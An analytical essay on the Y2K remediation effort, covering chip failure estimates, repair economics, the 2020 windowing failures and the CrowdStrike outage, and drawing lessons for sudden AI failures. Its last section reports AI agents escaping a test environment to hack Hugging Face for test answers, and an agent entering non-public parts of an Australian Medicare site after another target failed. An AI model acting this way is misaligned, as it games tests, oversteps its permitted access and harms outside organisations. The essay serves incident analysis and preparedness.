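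In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips to fail. After further tests in the last quarter of 1999, the estimate was 0.001 per cent, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. On a million chips, the difference is:

- at 2 per cent, 1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000 failures;
- at 3 per cent, 1,000,000 × 0.03 = 30,000 failures;
- at 0.001 per cent, 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10 failures.

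If the later estimate was right, the earlier one was 2,000 to 3,000 times too high. Even so, with perhaps 30 to 50 billion chips in the world, a failure rate of 0.001 per cent would have meant 300,000 to 500,000 failures. Most would have been harmless, but engineers still needed to find the few faulty chips that controlled something dangerous.

Equipment can also have a higher failure rate than the chips it contains. Thomas describes tests by the food company Kraft on 832 programmable controllers. About 83 used dates, and about three of those (4 per cent) had a date fault. That is roughly 0.4 per cent of all the controllers, far below the early forecast for chips but 400 times the later one. Kraft treated all its controllers as critical because a line that overcooked or undercooked food would have to stop.

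Koskinen said the equipment was riskier than the chips. Runway lights, for example, did not contain chips that depended on the date, but the control system that switched them on and off did. Many chips passed information to a computer, and engineers could often protect the whole installation by updating that computer. The IYCC added that a "failure" in such equipment often gave managers wrong information rather than interrupting service.

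Quiggin thought people could have worked out in advance that embedded systems were safe. Changing a battery or losing power would often reset a device's date, so a device that could not work with a wrong date would already have failed. This is a good argument for devices that need today's date, but it doesn't work for those that only measure how much time has passed.

Brown and Campbell described a device that might control the flow in a pump by subtracting a starting time from a finishing time. The date on its clock could be wrong for years without causing trouble, because both readings would be wrong by the same amount. But if a 20-second measurement started ten seconds before the clock reached 2000, the year would change from 99 to 00 partway through, and the device could calculate that time had run backwards by almost a century. Staff could often fix this by switching the device off and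 on again, so waiting for the failure was reasonable if a brief stop was safe.

### When is it cheaper to wait?

Brown and Campbell agreed that fixing on failure was the cheapest policy for some firms. They cited a survey in which about 10 per cent of businesses were using it for equipment with embedded chips. For a single firm, the choice depends on five things: the cost of repair in advance (R), the chance that the unrepaired system will fail (p), the cost of repair afterwards (F), the loss for each day without the system (L), and the number of days before it works again (D). If the advance repair is fully effective, it is cheaper when:

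R < p × (F + L × D)

The following example is hypothetical. A distributor can spend $100,000 on finding, fixing and testing the date faults in its ordering system. If it waits, the system has a 50 per cent chance of failing. A repair after failure would cost $40,000, because the programmers would know where to look, and would take four days. The firm would lose $20,000 a day during that time. The expected cost of waiting is:

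0.5 × ($40,000 + $20,000 × 4) = $60,000

The firm should therefore wait, as long as it can find programmers when it needs them. Now suppose that 1,000 firms have the same system and only 50 teams can repair it. Each team needs four days for each firm. If all 1,000 wait, about 500 systems fail on the same morning. The teams repair the first 50 in four days and the last 50 only after 40 days, so the average firm is without its system for 22 days. The expected cost of waiting rises to:

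0.5 × ($40,000 + $20,000 × 22) = $240,000

Repair in advance is now much cheaper, although neither the fault nor the repair has changed. The result depends on how many other firms wait:

| Firms that wait | Systems that fail together | Average days without the system | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of repair in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 4 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| 300 | 150 | 8 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
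| 1,000 | 500 | 22 | $240,000 | $100,000 |

If 900 of 1,000 firms repair their systems early, the other 100 save money by waiting, because repair teams are then free to help them. So even if a small firm or a country that started late did well, that wouldn't show that everyone could have waited. The calculation also leaves out harm to others. A distributor counts its own lost sales, but not the losses of a hospital that runs out of supplies.

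Quiggin had a good answer, which was that most business failures would not happen together. Gartner forecast that only 10 per cent would occur on 1 January, or 50 of the 500 failures in this example. The 50 teams could start on all of them at once, and if the rest were spread evenly over the other months, no firm would have to wait for help. The expected cost would fall back to $60,000. The figures were only a forecast, but they came from a firm that had helped to raise the alarm.

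Embedded systems were more likely to fail together, because many of their clocks would reach midnight at the same time. Brown and Campbell expected most embedded system failures around the rollover, and in November 1999 they reported that waiting lists for some devices were already long. Repairers might have become very scarce if 2 or 3 per cent of chips had failed, but so few did that there was no shortage.

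### Business software and embedded systems

The evidence favours repairing large business systems in advance, because they could take far longer than four days to fix. Union Pacific, an American railway, estimated that converting its 12 million lines of code would take 200,000 working hours, or a year's work for 100 people. A bank that had waited for its main systems to fail could not have stayed closed while programmers did that much work. Quiggin accepted repairs to critical systems, but his example of a navigation computer suggests a narrower group of systems than banks and benefit offices needed to repair. A monthly payroll program does not need to be available every second, but its failure could leave thousands of people without money.

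The case for waiting is strongest for small organisations with simple, standard software. They could often install a patch or enter a date by hand, and their failures usually affected few other people. But waiting works only if somebody notices the failure. The laboratory in Sheffield took almost five months to act on a screening error that its staff could fix in under an hour. An anonymous software engineer who had worked on laboratory systems wrote in the comments on Quiggin's blog that even a short stoppage can do harm and leave a backlog, because blood samples spoil and some tests are urgent.

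The danger from embedded systems was greatly overstated, but people could learn this only by testing them. Engineers had good reason to examine controllers in power stations, chemical plants and hospitals, where one failure could kill someone. Even in 1998, they had much less reason to check every device in an office, because the owner could replace something like a microwave oven if it stopped working.

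### Judging the decision by what people knew

The calm rollover cannot show that a manager was wrong to order repairs in 1998, just as a house that never burns down cannot show that its owner was wrong to buy fire insurance. In 1998, a factory with 1,000 embedded chips had reason to expect 20 or 30 failures and did not know where they would be, so a search was justified. Under the estimate from late 1999, the same factory could expect one-hundredth of a failure, which did not justify continuing to check low-risk equipment.

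People who knew the systems well remained unsure until the end. At the conference Umpleby attended, an annoyed audience member asked Joe Weiss of the Electric Power Research Institute why he had not told people the grid would work. Weiss answered that his colleagues had been fairly confident but might have missed something. John Boggs of the International Air Transport Association said the airlines had been uncertain "until the last moment".

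Official forecasts had become much calmer by late 1999. The IYCC predicted many errors but a "moderate" combined effect, as E-Commerce Times reported. In November, Brown and Campbell expected no more than a brief effect on American economic growth. These forecasts were much closer to the outcome than Yardeni's warning in *Y2K Book* (Yardeni 1998) of a possible recession as severe as that of 1973–74. Whether experts exaggerated the danger therefore depends on which experts are meant and when they made their forecasts.

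The Senate committee's defence, that inaction would have been dire, is too broad because it could justify almost any amount of spending. The danger of inaction was a good reason to repair a bank's payment system, but not to treat every small office the same way. Quiggin's criticism is strongest on this point. He argued that caution should not have meant trying to reduce every risk to zero, and that governments should have assigned someone to argue against the prevailing view. By 1999, that person could have pressed agencies to stop checking equipment that tests had shown to be safe.

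In his doctoral dissertation, *Approaching Midnight* (University of Pennsylvania, 2023), Zachary Loeb studied computer professionals, congressional committees, journalists and community groups that prepared for failures. He rejects what he calls "the condescension of hindsight", which treats Y2K as little more than a panic about technology. According to an article in the university's magazine *Omnia*, he thinks people overlook both how serious the threat was and how much work went into dealing with it. His research helps explain why reasonable people were worried, but their worry does not establish how much they should have spent.

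In an interview for KSJD's *Y2K* (2024), Loeb said that people remember the exaggerated early warnings and then "not much happening". Public opinion had largely settled soon after the rollover. Quiggin cites a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers in which 63 per cent thought Y2K had been mostly hype. Aidan Davison, an Australian environmental researcher quoted by Slate, pointed out that successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed.

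Governments could have gathered better evidence by running unrepaired copies of a sample of systems past midnight on separate machines and recording how many failed, how badly, and how long each took to fix. They would then have had measured values for the chance of failure and the length of the interruption. Instead, Australia accounted for its programme in a 17-page report that, as Quiggin complained, did not try to compare costs with benefits.

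## Which parts of the effort depended on knowing the date?

Everyone who worked on Y2K knew the deadline, whether or not they thought the repairs were excessive. Governments still took years to set up the bodies and pass the laws that coordinated the work.

### The timeline measured against the deadline

Senator Moynihan's letter to President Clinton on 31 July 1996 is a reasonable starting point because it asked for one person to lead the federal effort. He sent it 1,249 days, or 41 months, before the rollover.

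| Step | Date | Months left | Share of the 41 months already gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarterly reports from agencies | 15 May 1997 | 31.6 | 23% |
| President's Council | 4 February 1998 | 22.9 | 44% |
| Disclosure law | 19 October 1998 | 14.4 | 65% |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center (IYCC) | February 1999 | About 10.5 | About 74% |
| List of high-impact federal programmes | 26 March 1999 | 9.2 | 78% |
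| Order creating the Information Coordination Center (ICC) | June 1999 | About 6.5 | About 84% |
| Liability law | 20 July 1999 | 5.4 | 87% |

The count favors the government, since a federal working group had already met in late 1995. GAO records that OMB had given agencies until September 1998 to finish changing their code. Five of the seven steps in the table came after that deadline. The Council told its sector working groups to start assessing their industries only in October 1998, eight months after Clinton created it, and published its first national assessment in January 1999.

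A gas company that waited for the disclosure law before discussing faulty equipment with its rivals would have started with 14.4 months left before 2000. The industry's own estimate for finding and fixing embedded systems was 12 to 18 months, so a company that needed the full 18 would have finished in April 2000. Part of the legal obstacle could have been removed sooner. In the summer of 1998 the Department of Justice, which needed no new statute to do so, issued a letter stating that sharing information among competitors to solve Y2K did not by itself raise an antitrust problem.

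These intervals show how long coordination took under this deadline, and people might have moved faster with less time. Bank regulators, for example, brought in their Y2K standards without waiting for comments. But they already had examiners and legal powers, while the Council and the IYCC had to start from nothing.

### What people could do because they knew the date

Because managers knew the date, they could plan backwards from it. If testing needed a year, programmers had to finish their changes by the end of 1998, and Thomas notes that most companies set themselves that deadline. OMB could ask agencies for contingency plans in the first half of 1999 and for "day one" plans, covering the rollover itself, that autumn. The Council published a guide for small organisations when 100 days remained.

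The date was useful to testers for a different reason. It triggered the fault, so they could reproduce the failure whenever they liked by changing a clock. Stefan Weitz, who worked on Microsoft's internal systems, described the routine to IT Brew, a trade publication, 25 years later. His team copied code from live systems into a test environment, set the clock forward, sent whatever broke to the developers and tested it again. This took about a year. The Department of Housing and Urban Development ranked the links between its systems by risk and tested the riskiest under both current and future dates. The Navy rehearsed the rollover with a battle group at sea.

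Y2K engineers could test programs by setting the clock forward because they knew that the date itself would trigger the failure. An engineer who knew that a program would fail on 1 March, but not why, could prepare a backup but might set the clock forward and see nothing wrong.

Because they knew the date, employers could also cancel leave for one weekend and have the right people at work when the clocks changed. No employer could keep every specialist on duty for years in case something broke. Weitz's team checked Microsoft's services as midnight reached each time zone, starting with whether staff could log in and send email to the servers in New Zealand. By the time midnight had passed without trouble on the American East Coast, he thought they were probably safe. The ICC ran around the clock from 30 December and reopened on 28 February for leap day.

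Finally, the known date meant nobody could argue for leaving the work until after 2000. Only 13 of the 24 main federal agencies met the government's own deadline of March 1999. The other 11 carried on past it, which no agency could do with the rollover. Roger Grimes, who had run a Y2K consulting business, told IT Brew that having a defined date was "probably a blessing", in contrast to cyberattacks and to future quantum computers that could break current encryption. America's standards institute urges organisations to change their encryption by 2035, but nobody knows when such a computer will exist, so a manager can always argue for waiting another year.

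Knowing the date did not settle whether the danger was serious. Quiggin knew it too, and still argued that most systems should be fixed only when they failed. Programmers in the 1970s also knew when 2000 would come, but this did little to get people started early.

OMB and GAO disagreed over how much the known date mattered for other problems. OMB pointed out that Y2K was finite and had a fixed deadline, which made it much simpler than computer security, where the technical threat keeps changing. GAO agreed that Y2K was unique but thought central leadership and disciplined management would help with security too. OMB had a reason to stress the difference, because it opposed the new federal post that GAO wanted. OMB's point still holds for scheduling and clock tests, which depended on the date, but GAO's is stronger for the records and plans agencies made along the way.

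### What worked without a date

According to Koskinen, no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before Y2K. The Department of Defense did not know how many mission-critical systems it had. An organisation needs such a list to repair any fault across all its systems, and several agencies kept using theirs. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had recorded how its systems connected to one another and to outside partners, and by September 2000 it had used these records for several other projects.

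Contingency plans were just as general. The State Department's plans for the work its computers supported applied to any failure of those computers. A clerk who can issue a visa by hand can do so after a date fault, a fire or an attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said its planning had left it better prepared for several emergencies at once.

Agencies also learned whom to call. The sector groups had worked with more than 250 organisations, and the agency that ran Medicare had written directly to about 1.2 million health care providers for the first time. Companies learned which suppliers they depended on and which customers depended on them. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, many organisations that kept their old systems documented them for the first time.

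Complete inventories would have been useful even without a known date, but the agencies had managed without them for decades and made them only when a deadline forced them to. The agencies also had to keep the inventories current, because a list from December 1999 would have misled a technician in 2002 if nobody had recorded the equipment bought since.

### The repairs that ran out in 2020

The deadline also encouraged repairs that would not last. Windowing suited organisations that were short of time, but a program with the common pivot of 20 would read 2020 as 1920. According to Scoop's *Y2K bug has a 2020 echo*, which draws on a report in New Scientist, programmers reasoned that windowing gave them 20 years in which somebody might find a permanent repair or replace the software.

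Several systems failed as 2020 began. *The Pull of the Present* (2020) quotes New Scientist's examples, which include thousands of cash registers made by the Polish firm Novitus that could not print receipts. A wrestling video game stopped working at midnight, and its developers released a fix within a day.

In New York, parking meters stopped accepting credit cards and prepaid parking cards. Staff had to visit all 14,000 of the city's meters to repair them, according to *Y2K-Type Bug Hits New York City And Various Businesses 20 Years* (2020). The meters covered roughly 85,000 parking spaces, and Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* (2020) reports that wardens kept writing tickets.

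The best-documented case is a fault in Splunk, a program that companies use to search the records their computers produce. Splunk's *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020* traces the fault to a file that defined what a date looked like. The file recognised a two-digit year only if it began with 9, 0 or 1, which excluded 20. From 1 January 2020, an unrepaired copy could give new records the wrong date, and it might then delete them at the wrong time or leave them out of a search. Users could not correct the dates afterwards, so they had to repair the program and load the data again.

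Splunk's repair added the digit 2 to the list, which extended the range only to 29. The file also had a limit on timestamps that count seconds from the start of 1970, and would stop recognising them on 13 September 2020, when the count reached 1,600,000,000. The published repair raised that limit to 1,700,000,000, which the count reached on 14 November 2023. Two decades after Y2K, programmers were still choosing temporary repairs, even without an emergency to justify them.

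It is not clear how many of the 2020 failures came from Y2K repairs. A forum post called *The Millennium Bug*, which appears to be about Splunk, notes that the product was written after 2000, though it might have reused older code. New York's transport department said the meters' payment software had been "configured to end" on 1 January 2020. Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?* (2020) therefore warned that the cause might have been an administrative oversight rather than a date calculation. The failures show that software with a built-in end date can still be in use when nobody who remembers the date is left. They are weak evidence of how many windowed systems from the 1990s are still running, a number Thomas says nobody knows.

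Postponing some repairs was still sensible. A programmer who used windowing on ten systems in 1999 may have done more good than one who permanently repaired two. The mistake was to leave nobody responsible for replacing the temporary repairs. Some organisations instead set their computers' clocks back 28 years. If any of those machines are still running without a permanent repair, their clocks will reach 1 January 2000 on 1 January 2028.

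Haste also created security risks, because organisations let contractors into systems that only trusted employees had used before. GAO criticised the Federal Aviation Administration for allowing foreign nationals to work on software critical to air safety. The Senate committee said nobody knew whether this had led to a breach.

### The bodies that closed

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem closed on 29 February 2000, the IYCC was due to close the next day, and the President's Council followed at the end of March. In its final report, the committee warned that windowed software might fail at its pivot year, and that organisations still had to replace temporary repairs and clocks that had been set back abroad. It also saw a risk in dismantling successful programmes so quickly and losing their experts. By the end of March, neither the committee nor the Council was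 left to check whether anyone had acted on this advice.

The committee thought an international body like the IYCC could be useful for future problems, but did not propose keeping the IYCC open. A good argument for closing it was that volunteers had lent their time, and governments had let it bypass normal procedures, because the work would end soon. As a permanent office, it might have lost both advantages. A smaller team could still have kept the list of national coordinators and a register of temporary repairs.

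Congress also went back to dividing up oversight. The committee counted 15 agencies with money for protecting critical infrastructure, overseen by nine congressional committees, none of which was responsible for the whole subject. For Y2K, one Senate committee could question every sector.

### What passed into infrastructure protection

Clinton had already set a separate policy for critical infrastructure in May 1998, three months after creating the Council. Presidential Decision Directive 63 aimed to protect the country's essential systems from attack within five years. It led to information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), through which companies in a sector could exchange information about threats and weaknesses. By mid-June 2000, finance and telecommunications had ISACs, and officials expected several more by the end of the year.

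Clinton signed the directive that called for the ISACs 19 months before the rollover, so they did not grow out of its success. When he signed it, the Council had barely begun its work with industry and Congress had not passed the disclosure law. Concern about cyberattacks would probably have produced some kind of sharing arrangement without Y2K.

Y2K influenced how officials approached infrastructure protection. Richard Clarke, who coordinated that work at the White House, told a meeting at GAO that it was taking the same partnership approach as Y2K, and gave the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers as an example. Companies and agencies had practised working together, and the Department of Energy expected its relationship with the electricity industry's council to be valuable later. Clarke was seeking support for his own programme and had reason to associate it with a recent success,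 but both efforts did use industry groups, because private firms owned most of the systems.

The Y2K effort's influence on later law is easier to trace. In June 2000 a House subcommittee held a hearing on a proposed Cyber Security Information Act, which copied much of the Y2K disclosure law to encourage firms to share information about attacks. The bill did not pass, but the Homeland Security Act of 2002 gave some similar protection to information about critical infrastructure that firms voluntarily sent the government.

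Sharing warnings was harder in cybersecurity. Attackers might learn from a public warning where to strike before the owners had repaired the weakness, whereas publicizing a date fault could do little harm because nobody could make the date arrive sooner. The ISACs also had no final date after which members could stop paying for them or attending meetings.

### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

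CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused a common-mode failure that gave its victims no warning. Its Falcon sensor runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks, and the company regularly sends it small files describing what to look for. At 04:09 Universal Time on Friday 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty file, and computers that received it began to crash.

CrowdStrike explained the failure in a root cause analysis that August. One part of the software was built to receive 21 values, but the sensor supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as every file allowed any twenty-first value. The new file was the first in use to require a check of that value. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read memory it should not have used and crashed Windows. The company's tests had never used a file that checked the twenty-first value, and its automatic checker was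 built on the wrong assumption that the sensor would supply it.

The fault had been in the software for months, just as two-digit years had been in programs for decades. But nobody knew what would trigger it, so customers could not have tested for it as they could for Year 2000 faults, by setting the clock forward.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. The harm was much greater than that share suggests because many of the devices belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and other large organisations. When CrowdStrike withdrew the file, it was already Friday afternoon in Sydney and the start of the working day in much of Europe, whereas after the Y2K rollover most offices had a weekend to test their systems before they opened.

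Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it. A computer that had already crashed still had the bad file on its disk. When it restarted, Windows loaded the sensor early, the sensor read the file, and Windows crashed again, usually before the machine could connect to the internet and download the correction. Some computers downloaded the correction before crashing, so technicians could sometimes fix them by restarting them repeatedly. For many others, somebody had to start the machine in recovery mode, delete the file and restart it. If the disk was encrypted, they first needed a 48-digit recovery key. A firm that stored its keys on a server that had also crashed had to repair that server first.

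Suppose a hospital group had 10,000 crashed computers and 25 technicians, who each needed 15 minutes per computer. Together they could repair 100 an hour, so the job would take 100 hours, or ten working days of ten hours. Withdrawing the file after eight minutes instead of 78 would have reduced the number of crashed computers, but each one would still have taken 15 minutes to repair.

CrowdStrike reported that by the evening of 29 July, US time, more than ten days after the release, the number of its Windows sensors online was about 99 per cent of what it had been before the update. The number online normally varied by about 1 per cent from week to week, so the figure does not show exactly when the last damaged machine recovered.

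Some services took longer to recover than their computers did. Delta Air Lines told American securities regulators that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its chief executive said that a system for tracking crews could not process all the changes caused by the shutdown. Even with working computers, the airline had to locate its pilots and cabin crew and match them to flights.

The 1990s preparations that did not depend on knowing the date would have helped here. A firm with a current inventory could have found its crashed machines and sent technicians to the most important ones first. Staff with printed recovery keys and a practised manual procedure could have started work at once. But no firm could have known to arrange extra staff for that Friday.

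Afterwards, CrowdStrike also began releasing these small files in stages and gave customers more control over when they received them. Previously, it had let customers delay new versions of the sensor itself but had sent the small files to everyone at once. If it had sent the faulty file to 1 per cent of the affected machines and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the owners of the rest would have had a warning, as the aluminium plant in Tasmania did.

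## What would carry over to a sudden AI failure?

AI could cause trouble across many sectors in two main ways. In a shared-model failure, a model that many organisations use starts giving wrong answers or stops working for all of them at once, perhaps because of an update. This is a common-mode failure, like the faulty CrowdStrike file. In an agent incident, AI agents act against someone else's computers. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI disclosed two such incidents in 2026. Neither did great harm, but their dates show how long it can take to find out what happened and tell the people affected.

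### Nine days to trace an attack

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the test measured how well its models could hack. The agents had got out of an isolated test environment and searched Hugging Face's systems for the test's answers.

Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes what followed. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the effects of the attack, unaware that its own agents had carried it out. On 19 July it began investigating a break-in on its own network. The next day it asked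 Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it already had. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were dealing with the same incident.

Nine days into the attack, Hugging Face could block the agents but not switch them off. OpenAI could have switched them off, but it did not know they were attacking anyone. Y2K engineers rarely had this problem, because a faulty device, such as a pump controller, stayed in the equipment where it was installed.

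The Record reports that Hugging Face's security team tried to use other companies' leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. The team instead used an open-weight model, whose maker publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run a copy.

### 84 days to tell the Australian government

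In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent got into non-public parts of a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read files that included aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, when the agent first got in, to 10 September, when OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website. That count combines an American date with an Australian one, and by Australian dates the gap was 83 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November, makes it possible to divide up the delay:

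| Stage | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent's access to OpenAI's own record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the agency taking the website offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 |

The longest delay came before OpenAI knew about the incident. Its staff found it while looking back through billions of test and training runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it then needed time for "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, but the company could have sent a provisional warning while it checked.

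The Australian side was slow too. OpenAI emailed a mailbox for public tips, which staff checked once a day. They read the message almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email. That afternoon, one of the minister's staff had to ask the agency whether anyone had told the institute.

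A list of named contacts with telephone numbers, like the one that linked national Y2K coordinators, would probably have saved several days after the email, but it could not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed anything.

Both organisations also had reasons to keep the matter quiet. OpenAI's rules for publishing such cases put those that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying a public announcement is sensible because other attackers might use the weakness, but this does not justify a delay in telling the owner privately. Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

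### Would a second model help?

The evidence about shared-model failures is less direct. A hospital worried about its AI model might buy a second one from a different company as a backup. The second model protects the hospital from wrong answers only if the two models make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, using answers from two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies.

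Suppose a bank has two models read each document, and a person looks at it only if the models disagree. Each document has four possible answers, and each model is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and random, they give the same wrong answer on 0.05 × 0.05 × ⅓, or about 0.08 per cent, of documents. Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60 per cent of the time. The share rises to 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 1.5 per cent. Out of 100,000 documents, about 1,500 errors would get past the check instead of about 83.

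The study measured answers to fixed tests, so it shows that models share weaknesses, but not that they are likely to fail on the same day. Two companies are unlikely to release the same faulty update. A second provider therefore protects well against an outage, but much less well against a wrong answer that both models would give.

Many organisations may also depend on the same few AI companies. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, warns that a simultaneous failure of the major AI providers could disrupt banking, health care and food distribution. It does not estimate how likely this is or count the organisations that rely on each provider.

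American bank regulators knew that more than 200 institutions relied on First Data's Envoy system. Counting the customers that rely on an AI model would be harder, because many use it indirectly. A hospital may buy scheduling software from a supplier that sends text to another company's model, and the hospital may not know which model it is.

### How the two cases differ from Y2K

Y2K gave organisations years of warning time, meaning the time between learning that a failure is coming and its first harm. The two kinds of AI failure might give none, and they differ from Y2K in other ways as well:

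| | Y2K | Shared-model failure | Agents acting against outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Years | Possibly none | Possibly none |
| Knowledge of the fault | Engineers knew the cause and could trigger it by changing a clock | Users may see wrong answers before anyone knows the cause | The victim may see an intrusion without knowing whose agents are behind it |
| Availability of a fix | Several known repairs, which took a long time to apply | Often an earlier version, if the fault came with an update | Stop the agents, then close the weakness they used |
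| Whether the system adapts | No | Not unless somebody changes the model, though its inputs may change | Yes, agents can try another approach when something blocks them |
| Who can apply the remedy | The owner of each system, often with the supplier's help | The provider for a hosted model, each holder for a separate copy | The agents' operator, and the owners of the systems they entered |

The difference in adaptation matters most for agents. According to Information Age, the agent in Australia first tried to get non-public data from a different health agency and turned to the Medicare website after that failed. A date fault could not switch targets in this way. Engineers could also consider a Y2K repair finished until the program changed again, but fixing one weakness does not stop an agent from finding another.

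AI has one clear advantage over the systems of the 1990s. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can withdraw a bad version from every customer at once, while Y2K programmers had to repair systems one at a time. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the most capable model involved, a research prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it.

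A provider cannot do this with copies of a model that others hold. If the maker of an open-weight model finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it or be sure who has the old one. Such copies can still be useful in a crisis. Hugging Face relied on one when the hosted models refused to help, and a hospital with its own copy could keep working if a provider went offline.

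Withdrawing a hosted model can itself cause a common-mode failure, because every customer loses it at the same moment. If a safe earlier version exists, the provider can switch everyone back to it. Otherwise the provider has to weigh the harm from wrong answers against the harm from stopping the service, and it may know little about how customers use the model.

### The first hour of a hypothetical failure

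Suppose a provider updates a hosted model at nine o'clock on a Tuesday morning. A thousand organisations, including hospitals, banks and water companies, use it to sort incoming documents such as referral letters, fraud alerts and fault reports. Each organisation sends the model 500 documents an hour. After the update, the model marks 1 per cent of documents as routine when they are urgent. Another 50 organisations run their own copies of the new version.

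In the first hour, the model handles 500,000 documents for its hosted customers and gets 5,000 wrong. But each hospital has only five misplaced letters, and nothing on the screen shows that they are urgent. A clerk who notices one will probably move it to the right pile and carry on. The laboratory in Sheffield missed a similar error for almost five months, even though midwives complained.

Most of the Y2K tools would not help yet. Nobody would switch to manual working, because nobody would know they needed to. A status centre like the ICC, which treated organisations as working normally until they reported a problem, would show every sector as green. Staff could use their inventories and sector contacts only once they knew what to ask about.

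Supervising the provider could help if it began before the update. A regulator or a large customer could require the provider to release updates in stages. If only ten organisations received the new version in the first hour, the model would misplace 50 documents instead of 5,000.

Customers could also replace the Y2K clock test with a test of their own. A hospital could keep 1,000 letters that staff had already sorted and run them through the model after every update. It would expect this fault to cause about ten new mistakes, enough to make someone look closer. Unlike a clock test, this would work only if the saved letters included the kind that the new version misreads.

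### The first day

By early afternoon, a consultant at one hospital has asked why a patient's letter did not arrive, and a bank has found that fraud alerts are reaching the wrong team. The hospital and the bank each call their own software supplier.

Sector contacts would be useful in a sudden AI failure. If three hospitals told their association about the same problem, it could ask the others to check for it. But the hospitals might blame their scheduling software and the banks might blame their fraud software. Somebody would have to compare reports from both sectors to see that the common cause was the AI model both kinds of software used. An association that spoke only to hospitals could not make that comparison, but the President's Council could have, because it had groups for more than 25 sectors.

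Fear of lawsuits might slow the sharing of warnings. A hospital that told others about missed letters could be giving evidence to patients who later sued. The Disclosure Act of 1998 dealt with this problem, but only for Y2K. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 protects some reports to the government, but it is less clear whether it would protect a hospital that warned a bank directly. Congress could not pass a new law within hours of a failure, but one passed beforehand could cover early warnings of suspected AI faults, including those that turned out to be wrong.

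At five o'clock the provider finds the cause and returns all 1,000 customers to the previous version at once, but by then the new version has handled 4 million documents and misplaced 40,000 of them. The 50 organisations with their own copies of the model still have to replace those copies.

Every organisation would then need to know whether it had used the faulty version. A 1999-style list of the programs it owned might not show this. The list would also have to record which outside models those programs used, which version was running when, and which decisions depended on it. A hospital with such a record could start looking for its misplaced letters that evening, instead of waiting for its suppliers to ask their own suppliers.

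### The first week

The model now works, but its wrong decisions still haven't been corrected. One hospital has 4,000 letters from Tuesday to check, and about 40 are in the wrong pile. At two minutes a letter, reading them all takes 133 hours, or a full day's work for 17 people.

If the hospital also stops trusting the restored model and sorts new letters by hand, it needs another 17 people, since each hour's 500 letters take about 17 hours to read at two minutes each. It may no longer employ that many clerks if the model replaced them. Even the experienced staff at the power station in Kazakhstan struggled with manual control within a week. Working by hand is therefore realistic only for an organisation that keeps enough trained people and decides in advance which work can wait.

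Here too the hospital could use AI in a way that was rarely possible in 2000, by running Tuesday's letters through the earlier version of the model and having staff read only those that the two versions sorted differently. One person could read 100 such letters in less than three and a half hours. The provider would have to keep the earlier version available, and the check would miss any letter that both versions got wrong.

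A status centre would be most useful at this stage, but it would need to ask different questions from the ICC's, because an organisation could be working normally while a thousand of its past decisions were wrong. It would need to ask how many decisions each organisation had made with the faulty version and how many of those it had checked. It could then direct help to short-staffed hospitals before helping firms whose mistakes could wait.

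First Data reported to its regulators every two weeks, but in a sudden AI failure regulators would need reports every few hours. The customers would also be in several sectors, and bank regulators acting alone could require updates for banks but not for hospitals or water companies.

In an incident involving AI agents, sector contacts and the operator's records would matter more than customers' inventories. A status centre might notice that several unconnected organisations had reported similar intrusions. In July 2026, such a centre could have asked every AI company whether it was running hacking tests that week, and OpenAI might have recognised its own agents several days earlier.

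### Can the Y2K effort be repeated?

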